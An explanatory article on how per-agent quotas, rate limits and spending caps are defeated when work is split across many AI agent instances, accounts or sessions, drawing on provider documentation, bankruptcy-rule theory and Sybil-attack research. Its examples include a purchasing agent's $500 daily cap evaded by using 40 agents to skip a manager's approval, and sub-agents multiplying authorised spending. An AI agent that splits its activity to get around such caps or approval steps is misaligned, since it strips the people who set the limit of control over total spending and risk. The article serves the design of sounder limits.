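# Evading per-agent limits by spreading activity across many AI agent instances or accounts

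## What is a per-agent limit, and what is it meant to bound?

A per-agent limit is a quota, spending cap or rate limit applied separately to each AI agent, or to each account through which agents work. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as searching, running code, calling other software or placing orders. Similar limits existed long before AI. Banks limit cash withdrawals per card, and shops ration scarce goods per customer. Such limits suit agents well because they are easy to enforce and work even when nobody can explain why an agent did what it did. But a per-agent limit restricts only what one agent does, while the person who set it usually cares about what all the agents do together.

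### A purchasing agent with $500 a day

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its supplies. The agent may spend up to $500 each calendar day on ordinary goods from approved suppliers without asking. Anything beyond that goes to a manager. An operating envelope is a bounded set of actions that someone has approved in advance and that the agent may take on its own.

The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who is responsible for what it does. The operator runs the agents and can see and configure all of them. The operator may be a contractor or the company's own IT department, in which case the company is both principal and operator.

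An agent instance is one running copy of the agent. The operator can run as many instances of the same model and software at once as it will pay for, so the company might start one for each of its warehouses. An instance can also start another, called a sub-agent, to do part of its work, such as comparing prices at forty suppliers while the original drafts the order. The suppliers and the company's payment provider each keep accounts, which are the records they use to track usage, send bills and enforce their rules. Several instances may share one account, and an instance may use accounts at more than one supplier.

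The company's limit of "$500 a day" becomes ambiguous once the second warehouse gets its own instance. It could mean $500 for all the company's agents together, which is an aggregate limit, or $500 for each agent, which is a per-agent limit. Whoever configures the software will pick one, possibly without noticing that there was a choice.

### Rates, stocks, thresholds and counts

Most limits on agents belong to one of four kinds, or combine several.

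A rate limit caps how much can happen per unit of time, such as 60 requests per minute. An agent that stays under it can continue indefinitely. A stock limit caps a running total, such as $1,000 of spending per month. Once the total reaches the limit, activity stops until the next period or until someone raises the limit. A threshold lets small actions through and sends large ones to a person, for example by requiring a manager's signature on any order above $500. On its own, a threshold doesn't cap the total, since the agent can place any number of small orders. A count limit gives each participant a fixed number of something, usually one, such as one vote per member or one free trial per customer. Count limits depend more than the others on telling participants apart, because there is almost nothing to measure except identity.

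The purchasing agent's rule combines two of these. The $500 is a stock that resets every day and a threshold above which spending needs approval.

One payment authorisation can include all four. AP2, the Agentic Payment Protocol, is a specification for purchases that agents make. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes an autonomous mode in which the user signs a document, called a mandate, that sets constraints in advance, and the agent then completes purchases that fit them. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user can set a permitted range for each payment amount, a total budget, a frequency such as monthly, and a maximum number of uses. To check the budget, the verifying party adds the requested amount to everything the agent has already spent under the mandate. If the budget is $1,000 and the agent has spent $900, a request for $150 fails.

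These constraints all apply to each mandate separately, so a second mandate has its own budget. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it does not settle how a sub-agent's purchases would count. AP2 is still more a design than a control in daily use. In July 2026, the software vendor Lumar found early pilots but no verified production deployment by a third party.

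### How a token bucket enforces a rate

To enforce a rate, a service has to decide about each request as it arrives. A common method is the token bucket. According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the company uses this method to enforce the limits on its API, the interface through which other software calls those models. The "tokens" in the name are permits, and "permit" is the safer word here because the short pieces of text that language models read and write are also called tokens.

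Take a bucket with room for 10 permits. It gains one permit per second, which corresponds to 60 requests per minute, and any permit that arrives when the bucket is full is lost. Each request that passes uses up one permit. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request. Starting from a full bucket, an agent might see this:

| Time | Permits available | Requests sent | Requests that pass | Permits left |
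|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 seconds | 5 (2 left, 3 new) | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 10 (16 new, but only 10 fit) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The size of the bucket limits how large a burst can be, and the refill rate sets the long-run average. If the bucket holds *B* permits and gains *r* per second, at most *B + rT* requests can pass in any *T* seconds. In this example, where *B* is 10 and *r* is 1, at most 70 requests can pass in a minute and 3,610 in an hour, compared with 3,600 an hour from the refill alone. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests per minute as one request per second. That amounts to a very small bucket, so a short burst can fail even when the total for the minute is low.

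The same device can measure the size of requests as well as their number. The cloud provider AWS sells a gateway that agents' calls to models and tools pass through. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* describes how the gateway estimates the number of text tokens in a request, deducts that number from the bucket before forwarding the request, and corrects it once the model provider reports the actual number used.

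The company's $500 limit works differently because it resets at midnight. The agent can spend $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01, for a total of $1,000 in two minutes, without breaking the rule. A bucket that holds $500 and refills at about $21 an hour would stop the second purchase, but it could still allow nearly $1,000 over 24 hours, from the full bucket plus a day's refill. So even for a single agent, "$500 a day" is ambiguous until someone specifies how the day is measured.

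### The quantity counted and the harm

In the purchasing example, the payment software counts dollars spent, but the company wants to limit unrecoverable losses, such as when the agent misreads an invoice or falls for a fraudulent supplier. The dollar count is a good proxy because one agent cannot lose more in a day than it can spend. Most limits also count a proxy for what they are meant to bound. A ticket seller that allows four tickets per account counts tickets to keep one buyer from taking a large share of a scarce supply. A web service counts requests because too much work slows its servers.

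A single limit can serve several purposes. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons for limiting use of the company's API: to prevent abuse such as deliberate flooding, to keep one customer from slowing the service for everyone else, and to manage the total load on its infrastructure. A per-customer count measures the second of these fairly directly, but no single customer's count shows the total load, which is the sum across all customers.

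Providers know that the stand-ins are rough, and they adjust them. AWS points out that a request limit counts a 50-millisecond request the same as one that streams for 90 seconds, so its gateway can also limit open connections. OpenAI limits both requests and text tokens and applies whichever limit the customer reaches first. A customer limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens can use up the requests on 20 tiny ones and have almost all the tokens left. Anthropic doesn't count most text that a model re-reads from a cache toward its input token limits. In its example, a customer limited to 2 million input tokens per minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache.

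The choice of time window also depends on the harm, since a short window limits peaks in use and a weekly one limits the total. For a few weeks, OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit on its coding agent Codex and on ChatGPT Work, and kept only the weekly limit. When it announced the return of the five-hour limit for Plus subscribers, 9to5Mac reported that an OpenAI employee had said on X that this limit smooths the load on the company's computers, which lets the weekly allowance stay generous.

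All these adjustments improve the count for one agent or account, but they don't limit how many agents or accounts there are. If each of *N* agents may do at most *L*, the total can reach *N × L*, so a per-agent limit bounds the harm only if something else bounds *N*. In older settings, something usually did. A company that gave every buyer on its staff a $500 allowance knew roughly how many buyers it had, because hiring another took months and a salary, whereas starting another agent instance takes seconds.

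*L* can also rest on an unstated assumption about how people behave. A flat monthly subscription makes sense if subscribers sleep, take weekends off and type at human speed. PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* opens with an agent that handles a developer's email and calendar overnight. By morning it has used more computing power than most users do in a month, and more than a $20 fee covers.

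AWS gives its gateway customers a technical version of the warning about *N*. A customer can have the gateway open a separate bucket for each value of a label, such as a user's name. A label that changes with each request, such as a request number, would give every request its own bucket. AWS advises against such labels because the number of buckets then has no bound and the limit may lose its effect.

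### Limits in force in 2026

Whether a provider's limit is open to this problem depends on the unit the provider counts by, which varies, as three kinds of AI service show.

Subscription limits apply to the subscriber's account. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan* states that Pro and Max subscribers have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, and that use of the Claude apps and of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, counts against the same limits. Dubey (2026), in *Claude Code Usage Limits*, explains that when a web agency runs several coding agents at once, they all draw on the same pool, and each sub-agent adds its own stream of requests. Running more agents therefore uses up the allowance sooner without enlarging it. Citing Anthropic's cost documentation, Dubey reports that a team of agents consumes about seven times as much as an ordinary session when the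 team members work in planning mode. OpenAI's *Codex rate card* similarly includes the tokens of any additional agents a task runs in the credits that task uses.

When developers call their models directly, OpenAI and Anthropic both count usage by organisation. OpenAI also counts it by project, and states that its rate limits do not apply per user. An organisation on Anthropic's API can set a lower limit for each of its workspaces, but the organisation's limit still holds if the workspace limits add up to more.

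In AWS's cloud gateway, the customer chooses whether a rate limit groups traffic by caller, target or tool, and a request must pass every limit that applies to it, according to *Add rate limits to a gateway*. AWS's AgentCore payments service limits spending by a smaller unit, the payment session. The service became generally available on 18 August 2026, according to NCFA's *AWS AgentCore Payments Brings Spending Controls To AI Agents* (2026), and lets agents pay for online services through x402, an open payment protocol. The developer opens each session with an expiry time and a maximum spend, which is $100 in the example in AWS's *Create a payment session*. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes the session as belonging to a single interaction with an agent.

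| Limit | What the provider counts | Against whom | Do several agents share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro and Max subscriptions (Anthropic) | Usage per five hours and per week | The subscriber's account | Yes, across the apps and Claude Code |
| Codex on a ChatGPT plan (OpenAI) | Credits, based on the model and its tokens | The subscriber's plan | Yes, including agents that a task starts |
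| Claude API (Anthropic) | Requests and tokens per minute; monthly spend, with standard caps from $500 to $200,000 | The organisation | Yes |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Requests and tokens per minute or day; monthly usage, from $100 to $200,000 by tier in late September 2026 | The organisation and the project | Yes |
| AgentCore gateway (AWS) | Requests, tokens and connections | The caller, target or tool, as the customer chooses | Depends on the customer's settings |
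| AgentCore payments (AWS) | Money spent before the session expires | The payment session | Each session has its own cap |

The limits in the first four rows are already simple shared budgets. An operator who starts ten more instances under one account gains no extra allowance under any of these limits.

If an agent passes on the identity of the user who called it, the gateway counts the agent's requests against that user's limit. If the agent obtains its own credentials, the user's limit does not apply to those requests, and AWS tells customers to add another limit for the agent. The gateway also lets traffic through when its rate-limiting service is down or when it cannot determine which bucket a request belongs to. These limits are a tool for managing traffic, so AWS tells customers not to rely on them alone for security.

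When a spending limit applies to each payment session, total spending also depends on how many sessions someone can open. In AWS's *create_payment_session*, each session lasts between 15 minutes and eight hours, and the agent's name is an optional field used for monitoring. If the purchasing company gave its agent a $500 session every morning, the $500 would work as a daily limit only as long as nobody opened a second session before the evening.

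If a limit applies to each account or organisation, people can evade it by adding accounts instead of agents. Anthropic's API rules partly address this. A new organisation may start in an evaluation tier with lower limits than the standard ones, which rise as it builds up a history of use. Anthropic says these low starting limits help prevent fraud and abuse. A new account therefore allows less use than an established one, but it still adds some capacity.

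## Why does dividing the work defeat the limit?

Under the purchasing company's rule, an agent may spend up to $500 a day, and a manager must approve anything larger. Suppose an employee wants $20,000 of packing materials this afternoon and does not want to wait for the manager. One agent would need 40 days to buy them, but 40 agents can each place a $500 order and finish within the hour. Each order is within the limit and needs no approval, so the manager is not notified.

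A party that controls *N* identities, each with a limit of *L*, can reach a total of *N × L*. An identity is whatever the limit counts separately, such as an agent instance, an account or a payment session. Reaching a target *T* therefore takes *T/L* identities, rounded up. With a $500 limit, $20,000 takes 40 agents and $20,100 takes 41. The same multiplication applies to other kinds of limit. If one token bucket passes at most 70 requests in a minute, forty pass at most 2,800. If each account gets one free trial, forty accounts get forty.

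Dividing the work can defeat a spending limit even if nobody intends it to. If an employee asks one agent to restock every warehouse, and that agent starts forty sub-agents that can each spend $500, the company has authorised $20,000 without anyone choosing that total.

### When another identity pays for itself

Someone who wants to get around a limit needs extra identities, which may cost something. Let the identity cost *c* be the price of one more agent or account that the limit treats as separate, and let *v* be what one unit of extra activity is worth to the evader after paying for the activity itself. Another identity brings in *vL* and costs *c*, so splitting pays when *vL* is greater than *c*.

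If the employee thinks that skipping the manager is worth 2 cents per dollar spent, each extra agent is worth $10, far more than it costs to start another instance. If the cost *c* is the same for every identity, adding a two-hundredth agent is as worthwhile as adding a second. The evader stops only when they reach the target or when further identities become harder to get.

The company's obvious response is to lower the limit, *L*. Suppose each agent costs $1 to set up, an assumption that favors the company. The employee still wants $20,000 of goods, and skipping the manager is still worth $400 in total.

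| Limit per agent per day | Agents needed for $20,000 | Identity cost | Gain left for the employee | Days for one agent to buy $300 of supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 40 | $40 | $360 | 1 |
| $100 | 200 | $200 | $200 | 3 |
| $50 | 400 | $400 | $0 | 6 |
| $25 | 800 | $800 | −$400 | 12 |

A tighter limit raises the evader's costs, and this employee gives up below $50 (*c/v*). But the company has set no ceiling. A fraudulent supplier who pockets nearly the whole dollar would still profit at $25, and at any limit above about $1. A low *L* most heavily burdens people who don't split their purchases. At $25, a warehouse that uses a single agent and needs $300 of ordinary supplies waits 12 days for them.

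The result depends on *c*, which is very small for software agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a voting protocol for knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together. The protocol gives every newcomer only a minimal voting weight, and the paper proves that an attacker with *m* new identities gains influence at most in proportion to *m* times that weight. The bound per identity holds, but the paper puts the marginal cost of an agent identity near zero, so *m* can run into the thousands. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers cited in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents each. These figures don't show that those people were evading a limit, but they suggest that anyone who sets a per-agent limit assuming *N* is close to one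 may be badly wrong.

### Charges that rise with use

A service can also charge for heavy use instead of forbidding it. Let *f(x)* be the charge for *x* units of activity by one agent or account, with *f(0) = 0*. The charge is convex if each additional unit costs at least as much as the one before, as when a water company bills heavy users at a higher rate per litre.

Splitting activity among agents never raises the total charge if the charge is convex and starts at zero, and usually lowers it. On such a curve, one *N*th of the activity incurs at most one *N*th of the full charge, so *f(T/N) ≤ f(T)/N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* shows that *N* agents doing equal parts of the work incur a total charge of *N × f(T/N)*, which is at most the *f(T)* that one agent would incur alone.

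Suppose an agent is charged *x²/10* for *x* units of activity, each agent costs 10 to obtain, and the evader wants 100 units. With one agent, the evader pays a charge of 100²/10, or 1,000, plus 10 for the agent, for a total of 1,010. With ten agents doing 10 units each, the charge is 10 per agent, or 100, plus another 100 to obtain the agents, for a total of 200.

| Agents | Usage charge | Identity cost | Total |
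|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

With *N* agents, the total cost is *1,000/N + 10N*, which is lowest at ten agents, where the two parts are equal. For any target *T* and identity cost *c*, the lowest total is about *2T × √(c/10)*, apart from rounding to whole agents, so it grows in proportion to *T*. The provider designed a charge that would climb steeply with use, but an evader who splits the work well pays a flat price of 2 per unit, or 0.2 if identities cost 0.1 rather than 10. An honest customer who does 100 units through one account still pays 1,000.

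A hard cap is the extreme case of a convex charge, with no charge up to *L* and an infinite charge beyond it. Splitting works so well against caps because it reduces the charge for activity beyond *L* from infinity to zero, leaving only the cost of the extra identities.

If the charge is linear, at 2 per unit, 100 units cost 200 however many agents do the work, and the identity cost makes splitting a small net loss. Volume discounts encourage customers to share accounts instead. Under a charge of *10√x*, one account with 100 units pays 100, while four accounts with 25 units each pay 200 in total, so four customers would save by sharing one account. A provider that wants to discourage both splitting and sharing has little choice but to charge in proportion to use, unless it applies a rising per-unit charge to total use, as some congestion charges do.

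### Rules that splitting cannot beat

Economists first developed this theory for bankruptcies. When a firm fails and its assets (the "estate") are worth less than its debts, someone must divide the estate among the creditors. A creditor might gain by presenting one claim as several, for instance by moving part of it to a subsidiary, or several creditors might gain by combining their claims into one. The formal model goes back to O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980), published as a journal article in 1982.

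"Constrained equal awards", a classic division rule, is very close to a per-agent limit. It gives every claimant their full claim up to a common cap, which is set so that the awards use up the supply. Suppose a computing service has 120 units of capacity and two customers each ask for 100. The cap is 60, so each gets 60. If the first customer instead uses two accounts that ask for 50 each, the cap falls to 40, and that customer gets 80 while the other gets 40. With four accounts asking for 25 each, the first customer gets 96 and the other gets 24. The total never exceeds 120, so the splitting doesn't overload the service, but it leaves the honest customer with less capacity.

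Under the proportional rule, each claimant gets the same fraction of their claim. Both customers receive 60% of what they asked for, so splitting a claim of 100 into two claims of 50 brings in 30 for each, the same total as before. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) proved that this is the only rule under which nobody can gain by splitting or merging claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) recounts that O'Neill had already derived the proportional rule using extra assumptions, including that equal claims are treated equally, that the rule is continuous, and that claimants who claim nothing don't affect the result. De Frutos showed that the extra assumptions were unnecessary.

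Suppose all claims are in whole dollars, and every claim is split into one-dollar claims under separate names. These claims are equal, so they must receive equal awards. If splitting and merging can never change what a party gets, a creditor with a $300 claim must receive the same total as 300 one-dollar claims, which is the proportional share.

The copies in this argument are identical, much like instances of one AI agent. In *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) found that when claims are positive rational numbers, the proportional rule is the only rule that identical claimants cannot manipulate by splitting or merging their claims.

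De Frutos also showed when a rule resists just one of the two manoeuvres. Among rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally and stay consistent when some claimants take their awards and leave, a rule resists splitting exactly when the award is a convex function of the claim, and resists merging exactly when it is concave. These conditions are reversed for charges, because people want large awards but small charges. Under equal awards, the award rises with the claim and then goes flat, which makes it concave, so claimants can gain by splitting. De Frutos's example uses a rule from the Talmud that, when the estate is small, caps each award at half the claim or at a common amount, whichever is lower. Four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400 from an estate of 400, and the one with the largest claim receives 125. By posing as two creditors with claims of 200 each, that creditor would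 receive 175 in total.

"Constrained equal losses", which takes the same amount off every claim, down to zero, has the opposite weakness, because claimants can gain by merging. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) gives an example in which two claimants, each with a claim of 1, gain by merging against a third with a claim of 2. De Frutos describes the merge-proof rules as roughly egalitarian in what people gain and the split-proof rules as egalitarian in what they lose. This is awkward for anyone designing limits, because the rules that most favor small users are also the most exposed to splitting.

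The proportional rule also emerges from cryptocurrency mining, where computers compete for a reward and one owner can register under as many names as it likes. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved it to be the only rule that ignores names, hands out the whole reward, and gives miners no reason to split up or to pool their computing power. Their counterexamples show which conditions matter:

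- If pooling is harmless, other rules are available. Sharing the reward in proportion to the square of each miner's power defeats splitting: a miner with 2 units against a rival with 2 gets half, but only a third after dividing into two miners with 1 unit each. The same rule rewards pooling.
- If splitting is harmless, sharing by square roots resists pooling. It fails badly against splitting. A miner with 4 units against a rival with 4 gets half, and four one-unit miners would get two thirds.
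- If the designer may hold back part of the reward, scaled-down versions of the proportional rule work too, as does paying nobody anything.
- If one miner wins the whole reward at random and miners dislike risk, no rule that ever pays out can prevent both. People pool to smooth their income. Paying each miner a certain fraction of the reward removes the problem.

Splitting a job can get it through a queue sooner. Suppose a server runs the shortest jobs first, and a three-hour job has to wait for a two-hour one, so it finishes after five hours. If its owner submits it as three one-hour jobs, all of them run first and finish after three hours. *Split-Proof Probabilistic Scheduling* (Moulin, 2005) describes this as reporting the pieces "under different aliases". The published version, *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008), proved that every fixed order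 of service is open to splitting, merging or both. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* shows that no system of cash transfers can prevent both splitting and merging under shortest-first service when the server has each job's length but not its owner's identity.

Moulin's solution is a lottery. The server draws the job that will go last, with probabilities proportional to length, and repeats the draw among the rest. The three-hour job then has a 3-in-5 chance of going last, for an expected wait of 4.2 hours. If it is split into three one-hour pieces, there is still a 3-in-5 chance that one of them goes last, so the expected wait is still 4.2 hours. This removes the gain from splitting only if users care about the expected wait. The lottery also adds some delay overall, although Moulin showed that the total is at most twice the smallest possible.

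Proportional rules withstand splitting because they make the number of identities irrelevant, but they don't cap what one party can take, which is the purpose of most per-agent limits. A ticket seller that divided seats in proportion to requests would be immune to fake accounts, but it would give most of the seats to whichever tout asked for the most. The rule therefore rewards inflated claims. In the model of Zumer and colleagues, people claim honestly under proportional division only if a false claim costs at least a dollar for every dollar claimed and a true claim costs nothing to prove. Metered pricing largely avoids this problem because customers pay for what they use rather than for what they say they need.

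A rule that doesn't need to deter merging can even penalise splitting. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) studies exchanges that forcibly close part of traders' positions in a crisis. It proves that under one of its policies, a trader who divides a position and its collateral across anonymous accounts can never reduce the total the exchange closes, and may increase it.

### Risk adds up as well

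Some limits bound the chance of something going wrong. Suppose the company accepts a purchasing agent only if its chance of a serious failure, such as paying its whole $500 to a fraudster, is at most *e* = 1 in 1,000 per day. The chance that at least one of *N* agents fails is then at most *N × e*, because the chance that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This bound is 4% a day for 40 agents and reaches 100% for 1,000, where it no longer rules anything out. To keep the chance of any failure below some level *d* using this bound, the company would have to hold each agent to *d/N*, which requires knowing *N*.

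The summed bound holds whether or not the failures are related, and independence barely improves it. If each of 40 agents fails independently with probability 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is *1 − (1 − e)^N*, or 3.9%, compared with the bound of 4%. Independence does make many failures on the same day unlikely. At $500 per failure, the chance of losing more than $1,000 in a day is about 1 in 100,000. If the agents instead always fail together, the chance of any failure falls to 1 in 1,000, but the company loses $20,000 on a day when they fail. The average loss is $20 a day in both cases, yet the difference matters a great deal to a company that could absorb two bad orders but not forty.

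Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, because they share the same learned parameters and usually the same instructions and tools. A forged invoice that fools one of them has a good chance of fooling the rest. Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer or built on the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more similar as their capability rose.

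These studies compare different models, and copies of a single model share more than any two different models do. But copies don't always behave identically. They see different suppliers and invoices, and most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this randomness by having each model answer every question five times before measuring how often wrong answers coincide. The forty purchasing agents' mistakes are probably partly correlated, and the company would have to test its own agents to find out how strongly.

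Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having several agents check one another. If two checkers each missed 1 error in 1,000 and failed independently, both would miss the same error only once in a million times. If they share a blind spot, the rate at which both miss it could be close to 1 in 1,000. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

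### When more agents do not help

*N × L* is what the limit allows, and an evader can't always use all of it.

In some tasks, each step depends on the result of the last, so forty agents finish no sooner than one. By Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of the work is strictly sequential, *N* workers can speed it up by a factor of at most *1/(s + (1 − s)/N)*. With a tenth of the work sequential, ten agents make it about 5.3 times as fast, and no number of agents makes it more than ten times as fast. Sequential work helps limits on bursts of activity more than limits on a running total, because an agent that has used up its monthly budget can hand its notes to another, which carries on from the same point.

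A shared bottleneck is more dependable. If everything the agents do must pass through something with capacity *B*, the total cannot exceed *B*, however large *N* gets. For example, a supplier with twelve pallets in stock can sell only twelve, regardless of how many agents place orders. *AgentValve* (2026) builds a payment system for open markets of AI agents around this idea, limiting the capacity of the connections that payments must cross. In its tests, an attacker with *m* identities got *m* times the intended amount approved under two simpler policies. Under AgentValve, the exposure stayed at the intended amount however many identities the attacker added. The organisation-wide limits at OpenAI and Anthropic work in much the same way for agents under one account.

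Splitting also fails when the goods are useful only in one piece. Forty agents with $500 each can buy packing materials in $500 lots, but they can't buy a $20,000 forklift unless the supplier agrees to divide the invoice. Similarly, forty free trials are of little use to someone whose project needs all its data in one account. Splitting therefore depends on whether the evader can recombine the pieces afterwards. Money and computing results recombine easily, and so do votes, which count the same whoever casts them. Tickets recombine if the buyer can resell them, but much less easily if each names the person who must use it.

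Coordinating many agents, so that they don't order the same boxes twice, also costs money. How far this restrains an evader depends on how the cost grows with the number of agents. In the earlier example, each extra agent is worth $10 to the employee and costs $1. If every pair of agents must also exchange messages costing 10 cents, the fortieth agent adds $3.90 in messages and still leaves a profit of $5.10. The gain from adding an agent disappears only at the ninety-first, by which time the agents can spend about $45,000 a day. If one agent directs all the others, so that they never have to communicate among themselves, the coordination cost per agent stays constant. That cost is then added to *c*, and there is no number of agents at which the employee has a reason to stop.

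## What does research on Sybil attacks prove about counting identities?

If identities are so easy to create that per-agent limits fail, one response is to make it harder for one party to pass as several. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early file-sharing networks, in which strangers' computers store and process data for one another. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to evade a rule that counts identities. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

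The field's founding paper, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an unknown participant can always pass as several, except under conditions that no large network can meet.

### Entities and identities

Douceur was concerned with redundancy. A storage network might keep a file on three strangers' computers so that no single dishonest owner can destroy it. If the three strangers are really one person, the extra copies add no protection.

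His model separates entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names under which others see them. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty entities can do anything their resources allow. Every message reaches everyone within a bounded time, but no entity has a direct link to another, because a link would show that a separate entity is at the other end.

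Participants can use public-key cryptography, in which the holder of a secret key signs messages and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An identity can then be a short fingerprint of the public key. Its owner can use it for years, and nobody else can forge it. But the owner can also generate more keys, so the cryptography doesn't show that two identities belong to different entities.

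The model's assumptions favor the defender, since messages always arrive and nobody can flood the network. An attack that works under these conditions should also work on a real network.

In this model, a participant can learn about a stranger from a trusted agency, from their own tests, or from other participants. Douceur's four lemmas cover what is possible without the agency.

### Testing strangers directly

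Two identities can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. A service can therefore give every identity a task that uses most of an ordinary participant's resources. It might demand a quick reply or require each identity to store a large block of random data.

The service can also set a computational puzzle, a form of proof of work. It sends a random number, and the identity must find values to put around it so that a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length string of bits, gives an output ending in a certain number of zeros. The only known method is trial and error. With 20 zeros, this takes about a million tries on average, while the service can check the answer by running the hash function once.

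Douceur's first lemma shows the limit of such a test. An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit can present *ρ* identities, rounded down. If the weakest customer's laptop only just passes the test, someone with the computing power of 40.7 such laptops can pose as 40 customers. Doubling the difficulty would cut this to 20 but exclude the customer with the laptop.

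Even this bound holds only if the service tests all identities at the same moment. Otherwise, as the second lemma shows, one laptop can pass the test under any number of names, one after another. Storage is a partial exception, because the service can keep asking for random excerpts of the stored data. Honest participants must then give up most of their storage for as long as they stay, although Douceur suggested that the stored data could be useful.

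A service that opens accounts on demand would struggle to meet this condition, because it would have to retest every existing customer whenever a new one signed up.

### Letting strangers vouch for each other

The third lemma concerns systems in which participants accept an identity once *q* others have vouched for it, instead of testing everyone. If *q* is 50, fifty colluding entities can vouch for as many invented identities as they like. Ten can do the same if they have the combined resources of 60 minimal participants. Each of the ten loses less than one identity to rounding down, so together they can get at least 50 identities through the tests, and those can vouch for all the rest.

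The fourth is more surprising, because it needs only one attacker with one laptop. Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants, each of whom tests newcomers at a time of their own choosing, and 50 vouchers are enough. The attacker proceeds in rounds:

1. It divides the honest participants into 20 groups of 50.
2. It passes the first group's tests under one name, using the whole laptop.
3. When those tests end, the laptop is free again, so the attacker passes the second group's tests under another name.
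4. After 20 rounds, it has 20 identities, each with 50 honest vouchers.

In general, the number of identities the attacker gets is the number of honest participants divided by *q*, rounded down. Everyone in the example except the attacker tested carefully and told the truth. A network that could tolerate faults in a third of its identities can now tolerate faults in only one sixtieth of its entities.

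Requiring 500 vouchers would limit the attacker to two identities, but half the network would then have to examine every newcomer. All participants could instead run their tests at the same time, so an honest newcomer would have to answer hundreds of challengers at once. Douceur showed that computational puzzles make this possible, because one search can solve many of them. The challengers must then compare answers to check that no two identities submitted the same one.

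Without a central authority, a defence needs participants to have nearly equal resources, everyone to test all identities at the same time, and each identity to have more vouchers than there are faulty entities in the system. Douceur proved the lemmas behind these conditions. He also judged that a large network can't meet them, which is hard to dispute when anyone can rent computers by the hour.

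### Who can act as the authority?

Much of the later literature accepted this conclusion. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification by an authority or described the problem without solving it.

An organisation can act as the authority without being a certification agency. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified each computer partly by its internet address, and so relied on the organisations that hand out addresses, whether or not its designers thought of them as authorities. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the system's protection against false identities without any change to the system itself. A service that allows one account per phone number or payment card depends on phone companies and banks in the same way, though those companies never promised to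 issue only one per person.

An authority also has to be acceptable to its users. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, noted that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity. They proposed an attester, a party that vouches to a service for a fact about a user, to give each person a single identifier for each online community. The attester would check who was asking but sign the identifier without seeing it, as one might sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. This design keeps Douceur's central authority but reduces what it learns.

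### Charging for a new name

Friedman and Resnick studied people who discard a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one, rather than people who use many names at once. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone can see how each name has behaved, but players can take a new name for free.

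If players treat newcomers well, someone can cheat, change names and be treated well again. In the model, cooperation can survive if established players often cheat those in their first round. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to about *1 − α/(2 − α)* if a share *α* of players leaves each round and new players replace them. With a tenth leaving each round, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better when the group is large and people occasionally make mistakes.

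Low starting limits for new customers, such as those in Anthropic's evaluation tier, resemble these dues. They discourage customers from abandoning an established account. They do less against someone who wants many accounts at once, because forty accounts can go through probation at the same time.

An entry fee makes the dues explicit, and a fee paid in money, unlike tedious registration steps, need not waste anything. But people value money differently. A player in the model gains 1 by cheating, so the fee must be worth at least 1 to that player. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who care only a hundredth as much about money as poor ones. To deter them, the fee must be at least 100, in units worth 1 each to a poor player. But a poor player who stays for an average of ten rounds gains only about 10 from the whole membership and will not join.

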